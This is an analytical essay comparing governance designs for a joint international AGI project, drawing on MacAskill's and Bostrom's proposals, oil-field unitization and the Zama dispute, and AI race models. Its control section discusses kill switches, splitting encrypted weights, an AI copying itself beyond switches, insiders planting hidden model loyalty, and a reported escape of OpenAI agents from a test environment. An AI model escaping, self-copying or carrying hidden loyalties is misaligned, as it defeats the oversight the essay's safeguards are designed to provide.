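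**Company value** is a useful measure because investors have already put money behind it. But in November, reporters calculated very different values for Anthropic from the same share price range. Sorace (2026) reported up to $1.02 trillion in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, while Dina (2026) reported $1.4 trillion in *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*. They presumably counted different numbers of shares. With OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion, Anthropic's share of a joint project between the two companies would be 45 percent using the first figure and 53 percent using the second.

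Share prices also move quickly. Anthropic's share price rose from roughly $82 to more than $110 in the week to December 1, around the time it joined an index of large companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). If OpenAI's valuation stayed the same, Anthropic's share of the project would have risen from 54 to 61 percent that week.

Each valuation depends on a forecast. PitchBook (2026) calculated that Anthropic's valuation at the time, $965 billion, required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin of 40 to 50 percent. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. PitchBook estimated that the company would be worth 70 to 81 percent less if its gross margin fell below 35 percent.

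A share price also doesn't cover everything a joint project would need. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits. An ordinary investor buys a claim on profits and a small fraction of the votes. The project would also want control over what Anthropic trains, which no market has priced.

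**Revenue** looks firmer because auditors check it, but the companies count it differently. Anthropic reports gross revenue, which includes money it shares with cloud companies, while OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate. An expert quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) said neither method is necessarily wrong. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told staff in an April 2026 memo that Anthropic's annualised revenue was overstated by about $8 billion. The figure was then about $30 billion. Cutting Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by the same proportion would lower its share from 63 to about 55 percent. Profit would be no better a measure, since both companies made operating losses that quarter.

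**Use of the system** worked for Intelsat, but AI use has no standard unit like the telephone minute. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, nearly all on free accounts, and close to 100 million paying users. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers each spending at least $100,000 a year. Counting people would give OpenAI the dominant share, while counting business spending would give Anthropic about two-thirds. A company could also increase use of its models by cutting prices, as OpenAI did in 2026 for ordinary commercial reasons.

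**Capital paid in** seems the simplest contribution to value, because a dollar needs no appraisal. OpenAI's March round drew $122 billion in commitments, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), and Anthropic's November sales brought in $119.5 billion. But if every dollar counted equally, someone who invested before either company had a product would get the same share as someone who invested the same sum last month. Companies avoid this by selling new shares at a price that reflects what they already own. An investor who puts 25 into a project already worth 100 gets 20 percent, but would get 33 percent if the project were worth 50. The share price therefore depends on an appraisal of the project, which Bostrom's model leaves to the stock market, except when one developer buys another.

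A formula also changes companies' behaviour if they anticipate it. AI developers that expected credit for compute would have a reason to order more chips, just as oil companies that expected credit for wells had a reason to drill more of them. Preparing for a joint project could therefore speed up the AI race.

### What each party adds to the others

Chips are of little use without a developer, who can't train anything without them. None of the six measures reflects this, because each is applied to one party at a time. The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, measures what each party adds to the others. If the parties joined the project one by one, each could be credited with the value its arrival added to the total. That amount would depend on the order in which they joined, so a party's Shapley value is the average over every possible order.

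For n parties, with v standing for the value of a group,

party i's amount = (1/n!) × the sum, over all n! orders, of [v(earlier arrivals and i) − v(earlier arrivals)]

Suppose A, B and C are worth 4, 3 and 1 alone. A and B together are worth 10, A and C 6, and B and C 5. All three are worth 13 together.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 4 | 7 | 2 |
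| B, A, C | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C, A, B | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 2 |

Under the Shapley value, A gets 46 percent, B 38 percent and C 15 percent. Dividing the 13 in proportion to what each is worth alone would give A 50 percent, B 37.5 percent and C 12.5 percent. C does better under the Shapley value because it is worth only 1 alone but adds 2 or 3 to any group it joins.

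Under both methods, each party gets more than it could earn alone, and each pair gets more than it could earn without the third. No party or pair can therefore credibly threaten to leave to get the method it prefers. A would argue for stand-alone worth and C for the Shapley value. B would side with C, because the Shapley value gives B one percentage point more.

The larger difficulty is estimating the inputs, which are a value for each party alone and for each possible combination of parties. Three parties require seven values, five developers would require 31, and the nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan would require 511. Investors provide a rough value for some companies on their own, but the combinations are all mergers that have never happened.

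A party could abuse this. Suppose C says it has an unpublished method that would work especially well with A's models, so that A and C together are worth 9 instead of 6. If the others accept this, A's amount rises to 6.5 and C's to 2.5, while B's falls from 5 to 4, although nothing about B has changed. B can't check the claim without seeing the method. A might be able to check it, but A gains by agreeing.

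The calculation also assumes that A would still be worth 4 alone if B and C joined forces against it. That is probably false in a race, because a developer is better off facing two separate rivals than the two combined. A's stand-alone value therefore depends on what B and C would do if A refused to join. Economists have extended the Shapley value to such cases, but the extensions need even more numbers that nobody has.

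The method can give a state a surprisingly large share. Suppose one country makes a machine that two AI developers need. Either developer can earn 10 with the machine and nothing without it, and the two together also earn only 10. The machine earns nothing on its own, but the country's Shapley value is 6.7 and each developer's is 1.7. Real chip supply is less one-sided, because the developers already have millions of chips. Still, a government with a monopoly on such a machine would find this calculation more persuasive than one based on revenue.

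### A political split

MacAskill's plan for an "Intelsat for AGI" mostly avoids such calculations. It simply assigns the equity.

| Holder | Equity | How they get it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| The eight other founding countries | 15% in total | Invest in proportion |
| All countries in good standing | 10% | Free |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23% | Buy it in stages |

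A country is in good standing if it has not trained models using more than 10^27 operations without permission and has not attacked a member. Countries in good standing would split half of the 10 percent equally and the other half in proportion to population. If 150 countries qualified, one with a tenth of their combined population would get about 0.53 percent of the project.

MacAskill defends the American majority as politically feasible. The United States already dominates AI, and he thinks the most likely alternative to an international project is one that the United States controls alone. He doesn't try to show that the country would contribute 52 percent of the value.

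This has an advantage over the formulas, because nobody has to reveal a method or agree on what a model is worth. As in an oil unit, even an unfair split can align the members' interests if each member's share of the costs matches its share of the returns, and MacAskill's founders nearly meet this condition. If all the paying members bought their shares at the same price, they would also cover the costs of the 10 percent given away free, so the United States would pay 58 percent of the costs for 52 percent of the returns. It would favour only investments that returned at least 111 for every 100 spent. The other paying members would have the same threshold, so they would agree with one another. The countries with free shares would pay none of the costs, so they would favour almost any investment, as royalty owners do on an oil field.

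But each country would still have to judge whether its share was better than staying out. Suppose the joint project is worth 150, so the United States' 52 percent share is worth 78. The United States would refuse if it expected 80 from going alone, but accept if it expected 70. A political split removes the argument over what each party brings, but the parties can still disagree about what they would get without a deal.

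The split also leaves several valuations to be made later. The eight smaller founders would have to divide their 15 percent, an average of less than 2 percent each. The Netherlands, home of the chipmaking-equipment company ASML, might reasonably ask for more than New Zealand. Members may contribute services or products instead of money, and someone would have to price those.

The political split leaves out the AI companies' models, methods and staff, which the project would pay for through the fee it agreed with its contractors. If several companies with similar abilities bid for the work, competition should keep the fee reasonable. If one had an unreleased model far ahead of the rest, it could charge for most of the value of that lead. The political split therefore seems much better suited to an agreement between governments, which have few models of their own to value, than to a merger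 between developers.

### Shares in a fast-changing industry

A joint project could start with rough shares and recalculate them later, as North Sea oil companies do. Revenue figures give some idea of how large the corrections might be. Anthropic's filing lists its quarterly revenue, and OpenAI's can be estimated from its reported growth rates.

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's part of the total |
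|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $1.4 billion | about $3.8 billion | 26% |
| January to March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | 45% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | 63% |
| July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's share rose by 18 percentage points in one quarter and then stopped rising. A contract based on revenue and signed in March would have looked badly out of date by June. If the companies had also shared $500 billion of costs by then, and the shares were recalculated for past costs, as is usual in oil, Anthropic would have owed OpenAI $90 billion. That is nearly as much as Anthropic raised in its stock-market debut, the largest on record.

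The prospect of such changes would also discourage companies from signing. A developer that expects its share to rise from 45 to 63 percent gains by waiting unless the delay destroys more than 29 percent of the project's value. On an oil field, mainly small companies were tempted to wait. In AI, two leading developers could both expect such a rise, even though they could not both hold 63 percent.

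An AI project has no fixed quantity to re-estimate, unlike a North Sea oil field, where companies can re-estimate the oil originally in place. The nearest equivalent would be to seal a copy of each member's best model when that member joins, and test all the copies later, once better tests exist. This would guard against exaggerated claims about unreleased models, but it would not measure unfinished research or staff ability.

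If the project instead based new shares on each member's latest revenue or compute, the members would keep competing for both. Capping changes to the shares would weaken that incentive, but at 2 points a year, the shares would take nine years to catch up with the change between the first and second quarters of 2026.

Selling shares in stages is more promising, at least for members that bring money. MacAskill would sell the 23 percent gradually to pay for successive training runs. If a successful run raised the project's value from 100 to 400, a 5 percent share would cost 20 instead of 5. Latecomers would know more about the project but pay more for their shares, so investors who believed in it would have a reason to join early. But each sale would need a new valuation, and a developer offering an improved model instead of cash could still ask for more shares than it would have got earlier.

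Staged sales would also need clear rules about who could buy and when. MacAskill's draft treaty invites companies with a market value above $1 trillion. In mid-2026 neither OpenAI, last valued at $852 billion (Fortune, 2026), nor Anthropic, at $965 billion, would have qualified, but by late November both would have. Under his draft, an expert committee would decide, if necessary, when the project has reached AGI, which would start the five-year deadline for a permanent treaty. Its ruling would be much easier to dispute than the gas-to-oil ratio that some oil units use as a trigger.

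The members could simplify the valuation by paying for some contributions separately. An AI project could rent compute at market prices, pay staff salaries and buy data, and treat these as costs, much as oil units pay for the wells and pipelines they take over. The shares would then cover only the models, the methods and each developer's agreement to stop competing. These contributions are the hardest for outsiders to measure, but a fixed share for them would not depend on who had rented the most chips that month.

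Even a fixed share would be risky, because it would depend on the state of the industry on the day of signing. In November 2026, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If that happened, a developer could gain or lose a large lead before the parties finished drafting the contract.

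## Who would control the single operator?

A participation share gives its holder part of a joint project's profits, but someone else runs the project day to day. Oil companies have long been willing to let one operator run a shared field, partly because of how they choose and supervise that operator, and partly because owning oil gives a company no power over its partners.

### Choosing, watching and removing an oil operator

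The operator is usually the company with the largest participation share, since it loses the most if the field does badly. The contract gives it wide powers and requires only its best efforts. Weaver and Asmus describe the model operating agreement that companies use most often outside North America and Europe. That agreement is meant for companies that share a single block, but a unit's operator does much the same job. Under it, the operator has exclusive charge of joint operations and decides how many people to hire, whom to hire, and what to pay them. Depending on the accounting rules, it can also charge the other owners for part of the cost of its local headquarters and home office.

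Even with equal shares, an operator may be tempted to charge its own office costs to the unit. Suppose an operator with a 40 percent share adds $10 million of these costs to the unit's bill. It pays $4 million, and the other owners pay $6 million. With a 10 percent share, it would shift $9 million onto them. A larger share makes padding the bill less profitable, but the other owners still need to check the accounts.

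When two neighbouring blocks form a unit, each usually has an operator already, and neither company wants to give up the job. Unless a government decides for them, they have to negotiate. Ecuador's model contract of 2002 gave a company first claim to the job if it had discovered the reservoir, if more than half of the reserves lay in its area, or if its plan would develop the field soonest and most efficiently. Two companies could easily qualify on different grounds.

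A committee of the owners supervises the operator, and its members vote according to their shares. The model agreement leaves blanks for the percentage of the vote that a proposal needs and the number of unrelated companies that must support it. If the owners choose 60 percent and two companies, an owner with 65 percent can block any proposal but needs an unrelated company's support to pass one.

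The owners of a unit must also choose whether to vote company by company or block by block. Suppose two companies own block A, with 30 and 25 percent of the unit, and a third company owns block B, with 45 percent. If each block decides by majority and then casts all its votes together, the company with 30 percent controls block A's 55 percent and therefore the whole unit. If the companies vote separately, the other two can outvote it by 70 to 30. At least eight of the eleven unit agreements that Weaver and Asmus examined had the companies vote separately.

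Owners of the smaller block may insist that major decisions require a supermajority or the support of at least one independent company from each block. Operating agreements also typically let a company that loses a vote on drilling a well opt out of drilling it.

The owners can usually vote to remove an operator that fails in its duties. The standard agreement for unproven federal land, in the Code of Federal Regulations, has sections on removing the operator and on its successor. Ecuador required every unit agreement to include a procedure for changing the operator without disrupting the field, but Weaver and Asmus found none in the country's own model agreement. Even a clear removal clause may be useless if the operator is also a large owner. If removal takes 60 percent of the votes and the operator holds 45 percent, the other owners have only 55 percent and can't remove it unless the contract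 bars it from voting on its own removal.

Owners can accept this because the operator earns most of its money from the same profit as they do. They can also take it to court, though that may be slow. When the owners of Prudhoe Bay recalculated their shares in the 1980s, their contract sent disputes to arbitrators but did not let them decide questions of law. The owners spent at least five years in expensive litigation while oil production continued.

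Controlling the oil also gives an operator no power over judges, police or the other owners. An operator that stole a year's output would still have to obey a court order to pay the money back. A company or government that controlled AGI might be able to ignore such an order.

### The fight over Zama

In 2015 a consortium led by Talos Energy, a Houston oil company, won the rights to a block in the southern Gulf of Mexico, where it discovered the Zama field two years later. The discovery well was the first exploration well that a private operator drilled under Mexico's energy reform, according to *Pemex entrega la propuesta de Plan de Desarrollo para el yacimiento Zama* (2023), a press release from CNH, the country's oil regulator. In May 2020 CNH concluded that the reservoir was connected to a neighbouring area belonging to Pemex, the state oil company. That July the energy ministry ordered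 the two sides to form a unit.

Talos and Pemex negotiated for more than a year over the shares and who would run the field. A study that Talos commissioned estimated that about 60 percent of the oil was in the consortium's block. An engineering firm that all the companies had hired estimated that slightly more than half was on Pemex's side, according to Hart Energy. The table combines the two estimates with each private company's stake in the consortium's block, as listed by Energy Magazine.

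| Owner | Share of the field in Talos's study | Share in the joint study |
|---|---|---|
| Pemex | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Sierra (Wintershall Dea) | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| Talos | 20.9% | 17.4% |
| Premier (later Harbour Energy) | 14.9% | 12.4% |

Pemex was the largest single owner on either estimate, which usually qualifies a company to be the operator. But on Talos's figures, the consortium as a whole had a comfortable majority. Given Ecuador's rules and the joint study, Talos would have had a claim as the discoverer and Pemex as the holder of more than half the reserves.

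On July 2, 2021, the ministry chose Pemex. According to Energy Magazine, the ministry cited the joint study's figure of 50.43 percent, Pemex's budget of 544 billion pesos, and its facilities for receiving and storing oil on the nearby coast. Talos and its partners had spent nearly $350 million and drilled four wells, while Pemex had not drilled on its side. The field lies under 168 metres of water, deeper than most of Pemex's shallow-water projects. Talos already had five platforms in deeper water on the American side of the Gulf, according to the Journal of Petroleum Technology's *Mexican Authorities Award Pemex Operatorship of Disputed Zama Field*.

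The ministry was part of the government that owned Pemex, so it had an interest in one of the parties it was deciding between. Lourdes Melgar, a former deputy minister, said in Mexico News Daily's *Government gives control of private oil find to Pemex, risks international litigation* that the decision was "not exactly an expropriation, but it's close".

In September 2021 Talos gave notice of a claim under the trade treaty between Mexico, the United States and Canada. It argued that the ministry had not shown it had considered efficiency, transparency and good industry practice, as its own rules required. Talos also complained that the ministry had set conditions a newcomer could hardly meet, such as high existing production in Mexico. The notice opened 90 days of negotiation, after which Talos could ask a tribunal for damages, according to IMCO's *Talos Energy usa el mecanismo de solución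 de controversias inversionista-Estado del T-MEC* (2021), an analysis by a Mexican think tank. Talos instead paused its claim during high-level talks, according to Offshore Engineer's *Talos Energy Pauses Mexico Oil Arbitration Bid Amid High-level Talks*.

The ministry confirmed Pemex as operator in March 2022. Talos had kept much more of its claim on the profits than of its control. It still held its 17.35 percent of the field and could recover its past spending under its contract with the state, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *SENER finalizes Zama unitization process, reiterates Pemex operatorship* (2022).

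Pemex gave up the role of operator at the end of 2025 but still owns 50.4 percent of the field. The partners agreed to replace it with Harbour Energy, a British company that held 32.2 percent and had absorbed two members of the original consortium. The ministry approved the choice, and the other partners may place key staff in Harbour's team, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Harbour appointed operator of Zama oil project offshore Mexico* (2026).

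In 2022, Talos's partners were due to make their final investment decision in 2023. In August 2026, nine years after the discovery, Harbour expected to be ready for that decision by the end of 2027, according to Harbour Energy's *2026 Half-year results* (2026). Pemex's heavy debts may have contributed to the delay, but the partners also lost years arguing over who would be the operator and what share each would hold.

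### Votes in an Intelsat for AGI

An international AI project would face the same problem if its largest owner were also the government with power over the operator. In MacAskill's plan for Forethought, the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the most likely contractors are American companies.

MacAskill divides the oil operator's role in two. Countries with more than 1 percent of the investment would sit on a board and set policy, while one or more AI companies would build the systems under contract. The project would own the resulting models, which gives the owners a clearer right to the work than a loose promise of best efforts would. But oil companies trust an operator mainly because it owns a share of the field, and that reason is weaker for a contractor, which earns a fee and may own little or none of the project.

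Suppose a contractor owns 1 percent of the project and is due $100 million when a model passes its tests. It discovers a fault that will cost the project $2 billion if nobody fixes it. The contractor would lose the $100 million payment by reporting the fault, but only $20 million, through its shares, by staying silent. An operator that owned 40 percent, as an oil operator might, would lose $800 million by staying silent. The board could reward the contractor for reporting faults or hire outside testers, but it would have to write and enforce terms that an oil unit mostly doesn't need.

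Most board decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These include which company gets the contract, what limits to place on a model's goals, and when to deploy or publish the model. Four founders could therefore block any major decision, even if they owned only a few percent between them.

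The other members would find it much harder to replace a contractor, because doing so requires two-thirds of the votes and they have at most 48 percent. If an American company ignored the board with the US government's support, the other members could not dismiss it. Enforcing the project's rules is a major decision that also requires two-thirds, so the United States could veto action against itself.

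The American majority could also grow without any change to the treaty. Companies and individuals may buy some of the 23 percent of shares that MacAskill sets aside for later investors, but their shares carry no votes. If the thresholds apply to votes rather than to all shares, the American majority would be larger if companies and individuals bought those shares than if other countries did. The plan is less clear about whether the 10 percent that countries in good standing receive for free carries votes.

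| Who buys the 23 percent | American vote if the free shares carry votes | American vote if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Countries only | 52% | 58% |
| Half countries, half companies and individuals | 59% | 66% |
| Companies and individuals only | 68% | 78% |

In the bottom row, the United States has more than two-thirds of the votes by itself. MacAskill's summary of the plan would still require five other founders to agree, but his draft treaty omits that requirement. Under the draft, the United States might be able to choose the contractor, deploy a model and even amend the treaty alone. This looks like a drafting mistake. Small members would need to notice it before signing, but restoring the founders' rule or counting two-thirds of all shares would easily fix it.

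### Switches and split models

MacAskill proposes two safeguards besides voting. Half of the project's compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. He wants these mainly in case the United States waits until the project has created AGI and then takes it over.

The plan does not specify how many leaders must agree before a switch works. If any one of the nine founders' leaders could act alone, and each had a 2 percent chance a year of doing so by mistake or under pressure, the chance of at least one wrongful shutdown would be about 17 percent a year. A founder could also threaten a shutdown to get better terms, much as an oil company can when its lease lies in a crucial spot. If six leaders had to agree, wrongful shutdowns would be very unlikely, but the United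 States could keep the machines running with the support of only three other founders. Bostrom mentions a similar device for his own model, which would let a set number of parties together disable the chips remotely.

The switches also have to still work after a takeover, when soldiers or engineers occupying the building could cut the cable that carries the shutdown command. Chips that stop unless they regularly receive a new code from abroad would be harder to take over, because cutting the cable would stop them too. Chipmakers would have to build in this feature long before anyone needed it, and the American government would have to allow it.

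Other founders could shut down the data centres on their own soil, but the United States would still have the half on its territory. The loss would slow the project, though a government that already had AGI might not need more compute to keep its lead.

MacAskill's other physical safeguard would protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. If technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could unlock them unless two-thirds agreed.

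Cryptographers have a standard way to divide a key like this. In the simplest version, the secret key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each member gets one point on the line. A line through a single point could cross the axis at any height, so one member alone learns nothing about the key, but any two can draw the line and read it off. To require six members instead of two, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine, so five founders who combined their points would still have no information about the key.

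This protects a stored model much better than a running one. A computer normally has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a government that seized a data centre while the model was in use might get a readable copy. The same risk exists during training, when the weights change constantly. Special hardware could keep them encrypted outside the chip, but whoever controlled the building would have plenty of time to attack that hardware. The contractor's staff would also know how to train a similar model.

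Both safeguards would probably work well against a contractor that disobeyed every government, because a company has no army and its data centres depend on power and land that states control. They would work less well against the United States. They would help against the AI itself only if someone noticed that it was out of control before it copied itself to machines without a switch. OpenAI's agents have already escaped from a test environment.

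### The danger of one project

If AGI can do nearly all economically useful work, it can probably do much of the work that a ruler now needs officials, soldiers and engineers to do. Those people can refuse an order, leak it or resign. Bostrom warns that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and military work, and so make a coup easier. Whoever controlled the only such system would need the cooperation of far fewer people. The controller could be a president who takes over the project, or a few executives at the contractor who secretly train the model to obey them.

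Secrecy would make this harder to detect. Few members of Congress knew of the Manhattan Project, and those who did learned very little. Even Vice President Harry Truman found out about it only after President Roosevelt died. A joint AI project would have good reasons to keep similar secrets, since a thief could copy its models. But the fewer people who could inspect a model, the easier it would be for an insider to give it a hidden loyalty.

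A single project would also remove the rivals that might expose or resist an abuse. If one of five developers trained a model to serve its chief executive, the other four would have a motive to find out and models that could help them. If there were only one project, its board might have to use the suspect system to investigate that same system. A mistake in training could be just as dangerous as a plot, because everyone would be using systems with the same flaw. MacAskill himself worries about concentrated power, and adds that incompetence at the project could let an AI take over.

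He replies that a coalition of democracies should check its members better than one government checks itself, because each country would fear the others and demand safeguards before joining. He also thinks few democratic leaders want to become dictators, so the median leader in a coalition is much less likely to want that than a leader picked at random.

Suppose that each leader independently has a 10 percent chance of wanting to seize power. A single country then has a 10 percent chance of being led by such a person. If nine countries had one vote each, a majority would require at least five such leaders, and the chance of that is less than 0.1 percent.

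But the United States would have more than half of the votes among MacAskill's founders, so the American president would be the median voter on ordinary decisions. The 10 percent chance would fall only for major decisions, which need the agreement of five other founders. Leaders' ambitions are also not independent, since the same political movement can win elections in several countries at once. A powerful member can also intimidate the others. The coalition still adds some protection, but most of the protection comes from the rules on major decisions and the physical safeguards.

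The project's researchers are another source of protection. MacAskill expects that some of the best American researchers would hesitate to join a purely national project, and that foreign researchers would grow nervous about helping the United States become wholly dominant. An international project would have to keep their trust. But researchers have the most influence while the project needs them, and an AI that can automate AI research would reduce that need.

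The allies' influence might fade in the same way. Before AGI, they could threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment. Afterwards, the project might already have all the chips it needed or be able to design around the missing parts. Members would therefore do well to secure their rights early because, unlike the Europeans in Intelsat, they could not count on having more bargaining power later.

In a broader defence of a joint project, MacAskill argues that without one, the United States would probably dominate AI alone. A developer that won the race outright might have no foreign owners to answer to, no board with a veto, and no duty to share its profits.

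The disagreement therefore turns on how likely the race is to produce a single winner. Let q be the chance that it does, a the chance that such a winner would abuse its power, and b the chance that the leaders of a joint project would abuse theirs. If several surviving developers would keep one another in check, a joint project is safer in this respect when

b < q × a

Suppose a is 20 percent. Someone who puts q at 50 percent should prefer the joint project if its own risk of abuse is below 10 percent. Someone who puts q at 10 percent should prefer it only if that risk is below 2 percent. Nobody can measure these chances, but MacAskill's case is much stronger for people who already expect one developer to pull far ahead. People who expect several developers to stay close together would see a joint project as creating the danger it is meant to control.

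### Relying on company law

Bostrom's Open Global Investment model relies on company law to restrain whoever runs an AI project. The company's directors would meet more often than usual and have more resources to oversee its managers. The host government could still regulate the company, stop it from selling a dangerous product, or halt development until it met safety standards. But the government would promise not to seize the company, impose punitive taxes, or force foreign shareholders to sell.

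Foreign governments could influence the company by voting their shares, refusing it access to their markets or pressing the American government through diplomacy. If the company had a legal duty to serve the public as well as its shareholders, Bostrom thinks foreign governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting that duty. As a last resort, they could seize any of its data centres on their territory.

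More independent parties could object under this arrangement than under MacAskill's plan, because managers, directors, regulators and courts would not all answer to the same majority of votes. In the version with several companies, rivals would also remain, although Bostrom notes that competition makes restraint harder. A company that refuses to build a harmful product may lose the business to one that agrees.

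Bostrom's plan is weakest in an emergency. Regulation takes time to write, and he accepts that decisions during a rapid advance would depend heavily on the values and competence of a few people. He suggests regular meetings with senior officials, government representatives inside the company, or an oversight board that monitors it continuously. Each step would help the government catch abuse by the managers, but would also make it easier for the government to take over the company.

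Bostrom also expects AGI companies to be more tempting to seize than arms manufacturers. American defence companies protect themselves partly by placing factories in politically important districts, where voters depend on the jobs. An AGI company might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for unemployment. He is counting on wealthy shareholders to resist a seizure.

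That might protect their money better than their influence. The US government already directs much of what private defence companies do without owning them. It is their main customer, controls who may see their technology, and can require them to fill its orders first. At Zama, Talos had a signed contract and the protection of a trade treaty. It kept its share of the field, but the government chose another operator. Shareholders in an AGI company could likewise keep their full investment but have no say in how a government used the company's models.

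## Would pooling the developers make the race less dangerous?

An oil unit both shares profits and merges operations, but AI developers could do one without the other. They could agree to share the winner's earnings while working separately, or they could put their staff and chips under one operator, which would set the pace for everyone. If profit-sharing alone removed enough of the danger, they would not need a joint laboratory.

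### What profit-sharing can do by itself

Suppose two labs compete for a prize of 100. The winner keeps a fraction s of it, and the loser gets the rest. If both labs are careful, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and there is a 10 percent risk of a disaster that destroys the prize. A lab that cuts corners raises its chance of winning to 60 percent and the risk of disaster to 15 percent. If its rival stays careful, the lab can expect

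careful: 0.90 × 50 = 45

cutting corners: 0.85 × (60 × s + 40 × (1 − s))

If the winner keeps everything (s = 1), cutting corners is worth 51, which makes it the better choice. If the winner keeps 60 percent (s = 0.6), cutting corners is worth only 44.2 and is no longer the better choice. The change happens when s is about 0.65.

The rival may not stay careful, of course. Suppose the risk reaches 20 percent if both labs cut corners.

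| What the labs do | One lab's expected payoff if the winner keeps 100% | If the winner keeps 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 45 | 45 |
| Only this lab cuts corners | 51 | 44.2 |
| Only the rival cuts corners | 34 | 40.8 |
| Both cut corners | 40 | 40 |

When the winner keeps everything, each lab does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so they end up with 40 each instead of the 45 they would get if both were careful. When the winner keeps 60 percent, each does better by being careful whatever the other does. Neither lab then has to trust the other to be careful, but each still has to trust the other to hand over the rest if it wins.

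The limit depends on how much cutting corners improves a lab's chance of winning and how much risk it adds. If it raised that chance to 70 percent instead of 60, the winner could keep no more than 57 percent. If it added only 2 points of risk instead of 5, the limit would be 56 percent. Labs would therefore need to share more when cutting corners is more effective or seems less dangerous.

Labs that share the prize would also need to share the cost of safety work. Suppose two labs split a prize of 100 equally, and one of them could run a test that costs 3 and cuts the risk from 10 to 5 percent. The test would add 5 to the expected prize, but the lab that paid for it would get only 2.5 of that, so it wouldn't run the test. If they also split the cost, each would pay 1.5 and gain 2.5. Oil companies match their shares of costs to their shares of output for this reason. A merged project would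 share costs automatically, while separate labs would have to audit each other's spending.

Sharing or merging also wouldn't make the labs count the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. If hurrying raised the total prize from 100 to 110 and the risk from 10 to 15 percent, the labs' combined expected profit would rise from 90 to 93.5, so a merged project that cared only about profit would hurry too.

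### Hostility and the number of teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents one of the first models of an AI race. Each team has some level of capability and chooses how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, it has a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

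In the model, enmity (e) measures hostility between teams. It is 0 if a team doesn't mind who wins and 1 if a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number of teams is n, and μ is the highest capability a team might have. When μ is large, skill matters more than risk-taking.

A team that gives up a little safety raises its chance of winning by 1/μ times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth e times its safety level. But giving up safety also makes its own victory more dangerous, and this matters in the 1 case in n in which it would have won anyway. If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the two effects balance at

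safety = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The formula gives the first column of figures below for μ = 1. The other two columns come from similar formulas for teams that know more.

| Teams and enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
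| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Merging reduces the number of teams, and profit-sharing reduces the enmity between them. Both lower the risk in this table, and Armstrong and colleagues recommended joint projects for both reasons. But they also found that adding teams makes the winner safer if skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then unlikely to be a weak team that had to take risks to compete.

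The information columns matter for anyone negotiating a joint project, because developers can hardly agree on participation shares without learning about each other's capabilities. If the talks fail, they will race with that knowledge. For two fully hostile teams that already knew their own capabilities, learning each other's makes no difference to the risk at μ = 1 but raises it from 33 to 42 percent at μ = 2.

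The model can't show how careful a single project would be. It assumes that the only drawback of caution is falling behind in the race, so a team without rivals would be perfectly safe. Budgets, deadlines and impatient owners could also make a real project less careful.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added profit-sharing to this model. Under a windfall clause, the winner gives part of any enormous profit to good causes. The losing labs also benefit, to the extent that they value those causes. Suppose two fully hostile labs know each other's capabilities (μ = 1), and both pledge half of the prize to causes they value half as much as their own profit. By the paper's formulas, the risk of disaster falls from 67 to 52 percent, and each lab's expected payoff rises from 17 to 24 percent of the prize despite the pledge.

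A lab would therefore gain from signing if the others did too. It could avoid giving money away alone by signing a pledge that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. Bova and colleagues found that labs gain most from such a clause when competition is most dangerous, and that they would rarely want to back out after learning who was ahead. This is more encouraging than the history of oil unitization, in which companies with good leases held out. But the finding assumes that a winner powerful enough to ignore the contract would still pay.

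### A race that nobody wants to win

Developers may race even if they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose the winner gains 100 if AGI goes well and the loser gains nothing, but each loses 100 in a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 60 percent, whoever builds AGI. The winner's expected payoff is then 40 − 60 = −20, and the loser's is −60. Both would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, each would rather be the winner.

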